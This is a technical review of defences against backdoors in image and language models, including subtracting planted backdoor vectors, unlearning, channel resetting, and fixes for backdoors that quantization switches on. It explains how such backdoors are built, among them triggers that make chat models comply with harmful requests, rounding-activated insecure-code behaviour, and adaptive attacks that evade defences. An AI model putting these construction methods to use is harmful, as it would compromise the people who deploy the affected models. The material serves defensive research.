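Even taken at face value, a similarity of 0.67 doesn't help the defender much. If the unknown vector and the planted one have cosine similarity $c$, subtracting the best possible multiple of the planted vector still leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the unknown vector's length. That is 75% for the mixed pair on ImageNet100 and 86% on CIFAR-100. Length doesn't directly measure attack success rate (ASR), so removing a quarter of a backdoor vector could stop a weak backdoor, but it is unlikely to stop a strong one.

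### Transfer is stronger in one direction

Pawlak and colleagues tested more directly whether one backdoor's vector affects another backdoor's trigger. They added both vectors to a model in varying amounts and measured how often one backdoor's trigger worked. Adding the other backdoor's vector often raised that trigger's ASR considerably. This transfer was strong between patches that differed only in position or in the random seed used to optimize them, and weaker between different target classes or data sets. The target classes in their CIFAR-100 experiments were all aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale), so even strong transfer between them would be little evidence of transfer between unrelated labels.

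Transfer was also asymmetric. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack, but a BadMerging vector did not strengthen a BadNets attack. Vectors for small patches strengthened attacks with larger patches much more than vectors for larger patches strengthened attacks with small ones.

Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. To first order, adding $\lambda v_2$ raises the target label's lead on images with trigger 1 by $\lambda\,g_1\cdot v_2$, where $g_1$ is the gradient of that lead. The effect in the other direction is $\lambda\,g_2\cdot v_1$, and the two products need not be equal. For a defender who plans to subtract $v_2$, the relevant product is $g_1\cdot v_2$, which depends on a trigger they don't have.

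There may also be a simpler explanation. BadMerging's trigger is inherent, so the pre-trained weights already respond to it, and a small shift toward the target label may be enough to make the model predict that label. BadNets' trigger is injected, so the pre-trained weights give it no such advantage. The same shift could then raise BadMerging's ASR sharply without raising BadNets', even if the two attacks had little structure in common.

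Pawlak and colleagues observed this head start when they merged only clean models. Injected triggers did nothing, while inherent triggers still worked on some images. They then merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones trained on the same task, giving each a weight of one tenth. The BadNets trigger worked on less than 0.3% of images afterwards, so merging had already removed that backdoor. BadMerging kept an ASR of 27.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on ImageNet100. When the other models were trained on five different tasks instead, they interfered less and BadMerging kept an ASR of 99.9%.

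This makes inherent triggers the ones worth defending against in merged models, although no backdoor vector contains the original CLIP's existing susceptibility to the patch. To remove that susceptibility, the defender has to make the merged model more resistant to the patch than the original CLIP was.

### Subtracting a white square

Pawlak and colleagues turned the transfer from BadNets to BadMerging into a defence, Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS). "BV" stands for backdoor vector.

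1. The defender picks any image data set and fine-tunes CLIP on it normally.
2. The defender fine-tunes another copy on the same data with a backdoor whose trigger is a white square covering 1% of the image.
3. Subtracting the clean weights from the backdoored ones gives the planted vector.
4. The defender merges the models received from strangers and subtracts a multiple of the planted vector.

None of these steps requires the attacker's trigger or target label. The table shows the results against BadMerging in the ten-model merge, with clean accuracy (CA) followed by ASR.

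| Coefficient of the planted vector | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 89.74% / 27.29% | 85.91% / 84.01% |
| 0.1 | 89.82% / 25.60% | 85.93% / 78.84% |
| 0.3 | 89.58% / 20.65% | 85.53% / 66.83% |
| 0.5 | 89.06% / 11.10% | 85.20% / 50.74% |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one point, and a larger coefficient always removed more of the backdoor. But at a coefficient of 0.5, the attacker's patch still worked on half of the ImageNet100 images, with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. Replacing the white square with the patch from the paper's BadNets experiments made little difference on ImageNet100, where the ASR at a coefficient of 0.3 was 65.26%.

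The defence barely reduced the ASR of a strengthened version of BadMerging that the same researchers built. At a coefficient of 0.3, ASR fell from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet100 and from 97.21% to 94.69% on CIFAR-100. The defence worked better on ViT-L/14, where a coefficient of 0.5 reduced the strengthened attack's ASR from 94.1% to 56.8% on ImageNet100 and from 32.2% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100. This larger model was harder to attack even without a defence, and ordinary BadMerging had an ASR below 0.3% on it.

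One would expect this pattern if the planted vector overlaps only partly with the attacker's. Subtraction would then lower the target label's lead somewhat, enough to change the prediction only when that lead is small. The researchers describe IBVS only as "a simple defense baseline".

### A harder test on six merged tasks

In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested IBVS on a more common kind of merge, in which each model contributes a different skill. They combined CLIP ViT-B/32 models for CIFAR-100, types of car, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pet breeds. The attacker supplied the CIFAR-100 model and wanted the trigger to work on pictures of cars.

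Without a defence, BadMerging had an ASR of 98.42%. IBVS reduced it to 64.18%, but average clean accuracy over the six tasks fell from 63.62% to 42.85%. Accuracy on pets fell by under 6 points, while accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.16% to 22.53%. A smaller coefficient would have preserved some of that accuracy, but the ASR would presumably have been even higher.

Zhu and colleagues blame the difficulty of separating backdoor weights from weights that the clean tasks need. The type of merge probably matters too. Averaging ten models that share one task keeps their common skill strong, so an error in the planted vector does little harm, whereas averaging six models that share no task leaves each skill weaker and easier to damage. Also, a rival team ran this test, and it had less reason to tune the baseline carefully.

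Abdelraheem and colleagues removed BadMerging from a merged model almost completely by subtracting a vector estimated from the real trigger. Subtraction can therefore work on merged models, and the problem is that the planted backdoor's vector is a poor substitute for the real trigger's.

IBVS did remove a different backdoor in the same study, one planted by LoBAM, an attack for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. IBVS reduced LoBAM's ASR from 86.12% to 8.56%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points.

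### Adding a trained vector instead

Zhu and colleagues propose adding a vector that they have trained to counteract the backdoor, which they call Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). Let $\theta_m$ be the merged model, $\tau_m$ its total change from the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$, and $\tau_a$ the anti-backdoor vector. The repaired model is

$$\theta'=\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\tau_m+\alpha\tau_a,$$

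with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This also shrinks $\tau_m$, so part of the backdoor disappears through dilution. The clean skills shrink too, unless $\tau_a$ replaces them.

To train $\tau_a$, the defender needs images that provoke the hidden behaviour. LFPM first splits the image encoder's features into a part that is useful for correct classification and a part that is not. It then optimizes a pattern to add to every image. The pattern should change the second part of the merged model's features as much as possible, and in a similar way for every image, without changing the useful part of the original CLIP's features. The pattern resembles a proxy trigger more than a stand-in backdoor because it comes from the suspect model.

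The defender then fine-tunes a copy of the original CLIP to classify images correctly with and without the pattern. During this training, LFPM repeatedly adjusts the pattern to find the version that harms classification most. It also evaluates how well the copy works when mixed with the backdoored model, since that is how the defender will use it.

Building and testing a mixed model at every step would be slow. LFPM avoids this with an approximation called cross-task linearity. If two models come from the same pre-trained weights, the features of the weight-averaged model are close to the average of the two models' features:

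$$f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_m+\alpha\theta_a\big)\approx(1-\alpha)f(\theta_m)+\alpha f(\theta_a),$$

where $\theta_a=\theta_0+\tau_a$. The error is at most $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)\lambda\lVert\theta_a-\theta_m\rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ bounds the curvature between the two models. The bound is therefore loosest halfway between them, and it grows with the square of their distance.

The table gives average clean accuracy over the six tasks, followed by ASR on cars. PAM is an existing defence meant to make a repair robust to small changes in the weights. For the adaptive attack, the researchers modified BadMerging to defeat LFPM. They trained it so that the encoder would produce similar features for triggered images and ordinary target-class images, and so that the attack would still work when its features were mixed with clean ones.

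| Defence | BadMerging | LoBAM | Adaptive BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.62% / 98.42% | 58.36% / 86.12% | 62.69% / 99.96% |
| IBVS | 42.85% / 64.18% | 38.77% / 8.56% | 44.01% / 80.06% |
| PAM | 46.72% / 4.42% | 52.19% / 3.07% | 49.09% / 18.14% |
| LFPM | 58.67% / 0.49% | 54.45% / 3.84% | 57.09% / 2.38% |

LFPM was clearly the best defence against both versions of BadMerging and about as good as PAM against LoBAM. The adaptive test is valuable because many defences fail once an attacker plans for them, but LFPM's designers also designed the adaptive attack, and an outsider might find a better one.

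LFPM needs more from the defender than IBVS does. The researchers used 10,000 images from ImageNet, and the repaired model lost the least accuracy on similar images. Under BadMerging, accuracy did not change on CIFAR-100 and barely changed on scenes, but it fell by 16.5 points on satellite images and by almost 10 on traffic signs. It would help to include images from those tasks if the defender has some.

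### Training away one backdoor can weaken others

For language models, the hope that backdoors resemble one another has better support, although the repairs mostly use further training and not subtraction. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. They gave the models eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words:

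- two that switch the output to French or German
- two that make the text positive or negative
- two that produce the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- two that switch the text to upper or lower case.

They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Removal took 20 training steps, or roughly 200 triggered samples among 20,000.

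Training away one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also disabled the French one. A control model trained on the same kind of text without any triggers kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's in nearly every case.

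The main exceptions were the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE". Removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time, but removing one of the two weakened some of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language. A defender who planted the wrong kind of backdoor could therefore train it away completely and leave the attacker's backdoor intact.

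Transfer also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages. The Gaperon models had learned their French and German backdoors during pre-training, and the researchers added the rest later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both the French and German ones. This order is closer to what a defender would face, since the attacker's backdoor will usually be in the model first.

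To explain when transfer happens, Bouger and colleagues compared how removals change the model's activations. For each attention head and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) $\ell$, they measured the average distance $d_b(\ell)$ between its activations before and after removing backdoor $b$, on texts containing the trigger for $b$. They then measured $d_{b'}(\ell)$ on the same texts for the removal of another backdoor $b'$, and added up the differences:

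$$\text{CASD}=\sum_\ell\big|d_{b'}(\ell)-d_b(\ell)\big|.$$

A small Cross Activation Shift Distance means that both removals changed each component by a similar amount. Smaller distances tended to go with lower remaining ASR, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models. ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped quickly.

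The correlation is less informative than it looks. A model that has stopped answering in French will have activations similar to those of a model trained to stop, whatever caused the change. The measure also does not account for direction, so it gives the same value for two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions. And a defender cannot compute it for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

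A bigger doubt is that the triggers all had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three words. To test this, the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They note that this pair had shown only limited transfer to begin with, so the test is inconclusive.

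### Planting a backdoor in order to train it away

Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant backdoors and then remove them, but did not test this on a backdoor they treated as unknown. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it on such a backdoor in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They assumed that the attacker's trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with such requests when the prompt contains the defender's own trigger, the word "BadMagic", and then fine-tunes it to refuse when that word is present. Each stage used 200 triggered examples, and the planting stage also included ordinary refusals.

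The unknown triggers were a long random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of each in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison method fine-tunes the model on refusals without planting a backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planting and removing a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
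| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

These results are much better than those from white squares on CLIP. The general helpfulness score rose slightly on Llama but fell by about half a point out of ten on Mistral-7B. ASR comes from 99 test prompts, so 1.01% means the attack succeeded on one prompt.

The random-string attack was easier to repair than it appears. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" already worked on 33% of harmful prompts in that model, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger. The attacker's backdoor had evidently spread to other strange words, so the defender started with a partial trigger. The other two attacks are better evidence for the method, because "BadMagic" initially worked on only 9% and 5% of prompts, yet the repair still removed most of the backdoor.

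Iwahana and colleagues explain the transfer by comparing how triggers change the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because both triggers lead to similar answers.

The method depends on guessing what the attacker wants. Removing a planted backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove an unknown one that made it comply with harmful requests. A defender could plant several kinds of backdoor and remove them together, but this would take more resources and put the model's normal abilities at greater risk. The researchers did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to be unlike the ones defenders usually plant.

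*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result with a method called Locphylax. The paper finds that planted and unknown backdoors cluster together in a compromised model's internal representations. Locphylax then fine-tunes the model to restore normal answers. The average ASR after repair was 4.41%.

### Comparing several planted backdoors

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, come closer to the weight differences used for subtraction. They make six pairs of models from the suspect one. In each pair, they fine-tune one copy on clean data and the other on the same data plus a planted backdoor, with a different trigger and behaviour each time. The difference for pair $i$ is

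$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}.$$

$\Delta_i$ has the same form as the vector of Pawlak and colleagues, but both copies start from the suspect model. Any backdoor already in that model is in both copies, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The defender therefore doesn't need a clean version of the original, and $\Delta_i$ describes what planting a backdoor does to the suspect model.

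Li and Kim do not subtract these differences. They use them to score each channel, meaning a group of weights belonging to one internal feature. A channel $j$ scores highly if planting changes it a lot and in the same direction each time:

$$s_j=\text{average of }\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert+\lambda\times\text{average of }\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big),$$

where the second average runs over all pairs of planted backdoors. They then reset the highest-scoring channels in the MLPs to random values, 3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. If the attacker's backdoor is in a LoRA adapter, they set 35% of the channels in the adapter's MLP updates to zero instead.

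The table gives average ASR over five attacks. Fine-pruning, an older method, removes channels that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model.

| Model and hidden behaviour | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim, full weights | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, negative tone | 28.16% | 10.94% | 2.10% | 0.91% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusing to answer | 82.01% | 45.64% | 6.67% | 10.76% |
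| Llama 2 13B, negative tone | 52.37% | 17.87% | 3.20% | 3.49% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusing to answer | 84.75% | 61.77% | 26.46% | 12.94% |

Using several planted backdoors worked better than using one. For one refusal backdoor in the 7B model, the attack success rate after repair was 40.91% with a single pair of models and 10.66% with six. Using more than six pairs brought little further improvement.

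In an ablation from the same work, Li and Kim ranked channels only by how much planting changed them, and ASR fell from 100% to 10.26%. When they instead ranked channels by whether the changes pointed the same way, ASR fell only to 77.04%. Combining the two criteria gave 10.66%, with slightly better performance on ordinary tasks than ranking by size alone. Different backdoors therefore seem to use many of the same channels, but the direction of the changes is a poor guide to which channels matter. This is relevant to subtraction because, unlike resetting a channel, it requires knowing the direction.

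A planted vector that matches the attacker's in only some layers may also leave enough of the backdoor for the trigger to work. In the researchers' earlier experiments, the backdoor's weight changes were spread over many MLP layers, and the trigger still worked unless they undid the changes in at least twelve consecutive layers. When they also undid the changes in the attention layers, that minimum fell to between four and six.

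*Plato's Form* (2026) describes the closest language-model counterpart to subtracting a planted backdoor. Its method, ProtoPurify, combines the differences between clean and backdoored models into a prototype, finds the layers where the suspect model's weight changes align with it, and weakens only the aligned part of those changes, by an amount the defender can adjust. The paper reports that, on two language models, ProtoPurify balanced removing backdoors and preserving ability better than six earlier defences, including against adaptive attacks. Because the method acts only on changes that resemble the prototype, it has little effect on a model without a backdoor, whereas IBVS subtracts the same vector from every merged model.

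## Backdoors that appear only after quantization

Estimating the vector is the hardest part of the repairs described so far. It is unnecessary when quantization activates the backdoor, because the defender has both the harmless full-precision model and the harmful quantized one. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives the exact harmful difference.

### How rounding can switch on a backdoor

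An 8-bit format can store 256 values and a 4-bit format only 16. The formats in these experiments divide the weights into blocks. The largest weight in each block sets the distance between neighbouring values (the step), and quantization rounds every other weight to the nearest available value. *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends these attacks to language-model agents, lists several common tools that do this when the user sets one option.

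Since many full-precision weights round to the same stored value, an attacker can change the full-precision model without changing the rounded one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, used this freedom in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a language model to misbehave and quantized it.
2. For each weight, they computed the interval of values that round to the same stored value. They froze the largest weight in each block so that the step could not change.
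3. They trained the full-precision model to behave well again, and moved any weight that left its interval back inside.

The final model looks harmless but still rounds to the misbehaving model from step 1. With the language model Phi-2, 98.0% of the attacked model's code passed a security check at full precision, but only 18.5% passed after 8-bit rounding. For the original Phi-2, 78.2% passed at full precision. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) later attacked GGUF, a very widely used family of formats, with similar success.

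These attacks on language models need no trigger in the prompt because the rounding itself activates the backdoor, so attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the rounded model misbehaves. Attacks on image classifiers usually need both the rounding and a trigger. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2021), the trigger worked on 0.4% to 22% of images at full precision and 94% to 100% after rounding.

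### Subtracting the rounding

QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, replaces the weights $W$ with $W'=W-\alpha\delta$, where $\delta=Q(W)-W$, before the final rounding. It tries a list of values for $\alpha$ and keeps those for which $W'$ and $Q(W')$ retain a chosen share, such as 95% or 98%, of the clean accuracy of $W$ and $Q(W)$, respectively. It then uses the remaining value with the lowest ASR, or $\alpha=0$ if none qualifies.

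Subtracting $\delta$ from the harmful model $Q(W)$ would only restore $W$, and rounding $W$ brings back the backdoor. The defender therefore starts from the harmless model $W$ and moves its weights away from $Q(W)$, hoping to move them far enough that rounding does not return them to $Q(W)$.

The main tests on image models used Qu-ANTI-zation and a version of the attack by Egashira and colleagues. The table shows clean accuracy (CA) followed by ASR for the second attack, with QVec required to keep 98% of the accuracy. "Noise" adds small random numbers to the weights before rounding. EFRAP, from *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), learns whether to round each weight up or down. LAC corrects the rounded model's activations layer by layer to match those of the full-precision model.

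| Model and data set | Bits | No defence | Noise | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 60.3% / 98.0% | 61.9% / 28.0% | 58.4% / 0.3% | 59.6% / 0.5% | 59.1% / 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 58.8% / 96.6% | 56.9% / 56.7% | 56.9% / 2.3% | 57.6% / 1.6% | no acceptable $\alpha$ |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% / 97.3% | 92.8% / 5.8% | 92.3% / 0.5% | 92.3% / 0.5% | 91.1% / 0.2% |
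| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.9% / 97.3% | 69.8% / 32.8% | 88.8% / 5.4% | 89.0% / 5.4% | 90.9% / 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 32.6% / 98.2% | 27.5% / 25.1% | 19.5% / 38.6% | 20.4% / 36.7% | 32.4% / 1.7% |

At 8 bits, QVec removed the backdoor almost completely, but at 4 bits the results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 still had an ASR of 18.20%. Requiring QVec to keep only 95% of the accuracy lowered the ASR to 9.30%, but EFRAP and LAC then had both higher accuracy and lower ASR. On Tiny-ImageNet, those two defences severely reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy and left much of the backdoor, while QVec removed nearly all of it with almost no loss of accuracy.

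For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet at 4 bits, no $\alpha$ kept 98% of the accuracy. Falling back to $\alpha=0$ is dangerous here because it deploys the ordinary rounded model, whose backdoor works on 96.6% of triggered images. A defender in this position should not use that model. The 95% rule, however, allowed a repair, which left an ASR of 10.03%.

On language models, Yang and colleagues compared QVec only with noise. They attacked Gemma-2B to make it mention McDonald's or refuse harmless requests, and StarCoder-1B to make it write insecure code. FP4 and NF4 are two 4-bit formats.

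| Hidden behaviour | Format | No defence | Noise | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's | 8-bit | 92.9% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| | FP4 | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | NF4 | 89.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 8-bit | 25.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| | FP4 | 60.7% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| | NF4 | 39.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Writes insecure code | 8-bit | 97.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% |
| | FP4 | 96.6% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
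| | NF4 | 95.3% | 36.1% | 11.2% |

QVec was clearly better than noise only on insecure code. There, the repaired model wrote insecure code less often than even the attacked model at full precision, which did so 51% of the time in the 8-bit experiment. This fits the idea that QVec moves the weights past the harmless model, away from the harmful one. But the repairs sometimes hurt performance on other tasks. In the McDonald's experiment with NF4, QVec lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, from 38.9% to 31.9%. Noise lowered it slightly further, to 30.7%.

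### What happens to a single weight

The second rounding undoes most of the small correction made by subtracting $\alpha\delta$. Yang and colleagues do not analyse this effect. The calculation below assumes only that rounding moves each weight to the nearest available value and that the step size stays the same.

With a quantization step of 0.1 and $\alpha=0.5$, a weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3, so its entry in $\delta$ is 0.04. The correction lowers the weight by 0.02 to 0.24, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.29 also rounds to 0.3, but its entry in $\delta$ is 0.01, so the correction lowers it to 0.285, which still rounds to 0.3.

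In general, write a weight as $w=q+r$, where $q$ is the nearest available value and $r$ is the remainder, which lies between $-s/2$ and $s/2$ for a step of $s$. The entry in $\delta$ is then $-r$, so

$$w-\alpha\delta=q+(1+\alpha)r.$$

The correction stretches the remainder by a factor of $1+\alpha$. The weight rounds to a new value only if the stretched remainder is longer than half a step:

$$|r|>\frac{s}{2(1+\alpha)}.$$

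In the example, this threshold is 0.033, between the two remainders of 0.04 and 0.01. The only weights that change are those already close to a rounding boundary.

So $\alpha$ controls how many deployed weights move, not how far they move. For $\alpha$ up to 1, each weight that moves goes to its second-nearest value, a full step away. If the remainders are evenly spread, the share of weights that move is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or a third at $\alpha=0.5$. A 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit step over the same range, which may be why QVec had more trouble at 4 bits.

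Assuming a fixed step is reasonable for the formats that Egashira and colleagues attacked. In those formats, the largest weight in a block sets the step. The format stores that weight exactly, so its entry in $\delta$ is zero, and for $\alpha$ up to 1 the correction cannot push any other weight past it.

### Removing a task vector, or re-rounding selected weights?

Yang and colleagues interpret $\delta$ as a task vector that turns the harmless model into the harmful one, and an appendix gives evidence that it is structured and not just noise. In attacked models, rounding consistently lowered the loss on the attacker's goal across prompts, while in clean models the changes were small and had no consistent direction. Rounding also increased the gradients of that loss in most layers of the attacked models.

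This is good evidence that $\delta$ carries the backdoor, but any successful attack of this kind almost guarantees that, since $W$ is harmless and $W+\delta$ is not. The evidence does not show that QVec works by cancelling part of $\delta$. Judging by the arithmetic, QVec seems better described as finding the weights with the largest rounding errors and rounding them the other way.

Li and colleagues had already tried that edit directly. On ResNet-18, flipping the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors was enough to bring ASR close to zero. QVec would make the same edit at $\alpha\approx0.11$ if the step were fixed and the remainders evenly spread. At 4 bits, flipping alone gave unstable results and could badly reduce accuracy, so EFRAP also tries to keep each layer's outputs close to those of the full-precision model. It needs 1% of the clean data, without labels, and took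 about seven minutes for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.

The attack suggests why large rounding errors matter. When the attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well, the weights that most need to change presumably move to the edges of their intervals, where the rounding error is largest.

The appendix also contains a test that seems to favour the task-vector reading. Yang and colleagues shuffled the entries of $\delta$ within each layer, which preserves its length but changes its direction. The shuffled vector worked best at $\alpha\approx0.8$ and the original between 0.2 and 0.4, from which they conclude that the direction matters.

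However, the two vectors re-round different numbers of weights at the same $\alpha$. With evenly spread remainders, a shuffled vector pushes only a share $\alpha/4$ of the weights over a boundary, or 20% at $\alpha=0.8$, because many entries point away from the nearest boundary or are too small to reach it. The original vector re-rounds 20% at $\alpha=0.25$, well within its best range. The difference in the best $\alpha$ could therefore come from the number of weights that change.

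Shuffling also does not make the final change fully random. A random shift of less than half a step can only move a rounded weight to its second-nearest value, which lies in the direction opposite to $\delta$. That would explain why plain noise is often a decent defence. On Phi-2, Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after 8-bit rounding from 18.5% to 97.5%.

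QVec's effect on the deployed weights is thus better described as selective re-rounding, although nobody has tested this description directly against the task-vector interpretation. A fair test would re-round the same number of weights in two models, choosing them by the size of their rounding errors in one and at random in the other.

### When the attacker widens the steps

If QVec works by re-rounding, it should fail when few weights are near a rounding boundary. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that creates this situation. The attacker plants a few very large weights, which make the quantization steps so wide that other weights in the same block round to zero, and this produces the harmful behaviour. The attack also works on AWQ, GPTQ and other popular formats that earlier attacks could not compromise.

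Suppose the step is 1 and a weight of 0.05 rounds to zero. With $\alpha=0.3$, the correction raises the weight to 0.065, which still rounds to zero. The model deployed after QVec is then nearly the same harmful model as before. Seo, Park and Park (2026) ran this test in *ReQOR* and found an ASR of 65.58% with QVec, compared with 68.17% with no defence.

Yang and colleagues had tested their own outlier attack and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The attack planted weights close to 10 to protect an ordinary rounding backdoor, but QVec still reduced mentions of McDonald's from 89.7% to 0.33%. On image models, the outliers mostly hurt the attacker. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, they lowered clean accuracy from 90.2% to 61.2%, and QVec still cut the ASR from 91.9% to 8.0%.

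### Choosing α without attack samples

Picking the $\alpha$ with the lowest ASR requires attack samples, but under the paper's threat model, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. The reported results are therefore closer to the best QVec can do than to what such a defender should expect.

One result also does not fit the stated rule for choosing $\alpha$. Lowering the accuracy requirement from 98% to 95% can only add candidate values, so the lowest ASR among them should not rise. For MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet at 4 bits, however, ASR rose from 1.69% to 12.86%. Either the researchers chose $\alpha$ differently there, or ASR on the images used to choose it was not a reliable predictor of ASR on the test images.

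The problem is less severe for language models when the attack needs no secret trigger. A defender can give the full-precision and rounded models the same ordinary prompts and look for new refusals, brand names or security holes. The defender still has to think of the right behaviour to test for.

Seo and colleagues avoided the choice by fixing $\alpha$ at 0.3 for four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Against three attacks that exploit rounding intervals, average ASR was at most 6.2% for any combination of model, attack and behaviour. But MMLU scores were 4.9 to 11.4 points lower than those of the undefended rounded models. None of the four models kept 95% of its score on average, so this $\alpha$ would probably have failed QVec's accuracy test at that level in many cases. Adding noise at a well-chosen level removed nearly as much of the backdoors and lowered the average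 MMLU score by at most 2.7 points.

Their own method, ReQOR, uses the harmless full-precision model as a reference. It runs the full-precision and rounded versions of each layer on the same inputs, taken from 50 harmless prompts, and finds the directions in which their outputs differ most. An add-on then restores the full-precision output along those directions. ReQOR needs neither attack samples nor $\alpha$. It reduced average ASR to below 4% in most settings and raised MMLU by 0.9 to 3.2 points over the undefended rounded models. Against the outlier attack, it reduced ASR to 0.33%. The full version increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, but a version with 32 directions per layer needed only 2.90 GiB and was nearly as effective in most settings.

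Seo and colleagues also tried taking the directions from the raw weight difference, which is $\delta$ with the sign reversed. With one direction per layer, this left an average ASR of 30.0% in three representative settings, while one direction taken from the outputs left 0%. Much of $\delta$ seems to be ordinary rounding error, and the largest part of $\delta$ is not always the part that carries the backdoor.

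## Projecting a direction out of the weights

Subtraction moves a model's weights a chosen distance along an estimated vector. Projection leaves no distance to choose. The defender picks a direction $d$, a vector of length 1, and edits a weight matrix $W$ so that its output never has a component along $d$:

$$W'=(I-dd^\top)W.$$

For an input $z$, the edited matrix gives $Wz-d\,(d^\top Wz)$, which is the old output without its component along $d$. Applying the edit again changes nothing, so a defender with the right direction cannot overshoot. But the edit removes everything along $d$, including components that come from clean inputs and components that were present in the pre-trained model's output before any attack.

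Projecting $d$ out of $W$ is also a form of subtraction. It replaces each column $w_j$ with $w_j-(d\cdot w_j)\,d$, which subtracts $d$ with a separate coefficient for each column. The coefficient, $d\cdot w_j$, depends on the weights in that column.

In the two-weight example, the weights are (1, 2) and only the second responds to the trigger. Treat them as a single column. Projecting out the ideal direction, (0, 1), gives (1, 0), the same perfect repair as subtraction with $\alpha=2$. With the faulty estimate $d=(0.6, 0.8)$, the coefficient is $0.6\times1+0.8\times2=2.2$, and the result is

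$$(1,2)-2.2\times(0.6,0.8)=(-0.32,\,0.24).$$

The clean weight now has the wrong sign, and 12% of the trigger response remains. Subtraction did not handle this error well either, but a defender who saw clean accuracy (CA) collapse could at least have reduced $\alpha$.

Projection removes any part of the trigger's effect that was there before the attack, while subtracting a weight difference leaves that part in place. Removing it helps against inherent triggers, but does harm if the original model used the same direction for something legitimate.

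### From activations to a weight edit

Defenders usually look for $d$ in the activations. They run the model on triggered and ordinary inputs, average the activations at some layer for each group, and take the difference. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such a difference of means captures a direction that causally affects behaviour.

This direction has one entry for every feature in a layer's output, often a few thousand at most, whereas a task vector has one for every weight. Finding the direction takes no training. To get a weight edit from it, the defender has to multiply it by the weights, which gives the change $-dd^\top W$.

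In a transformer, every attention layer and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Projecting $d$ out of all the matrices that add to this total prevents them from moving the total along $d$. One can also project $d$ out of the activations while the model runs, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls directional ablation. Editing the weights makes the change permanent and adds no computation per query.

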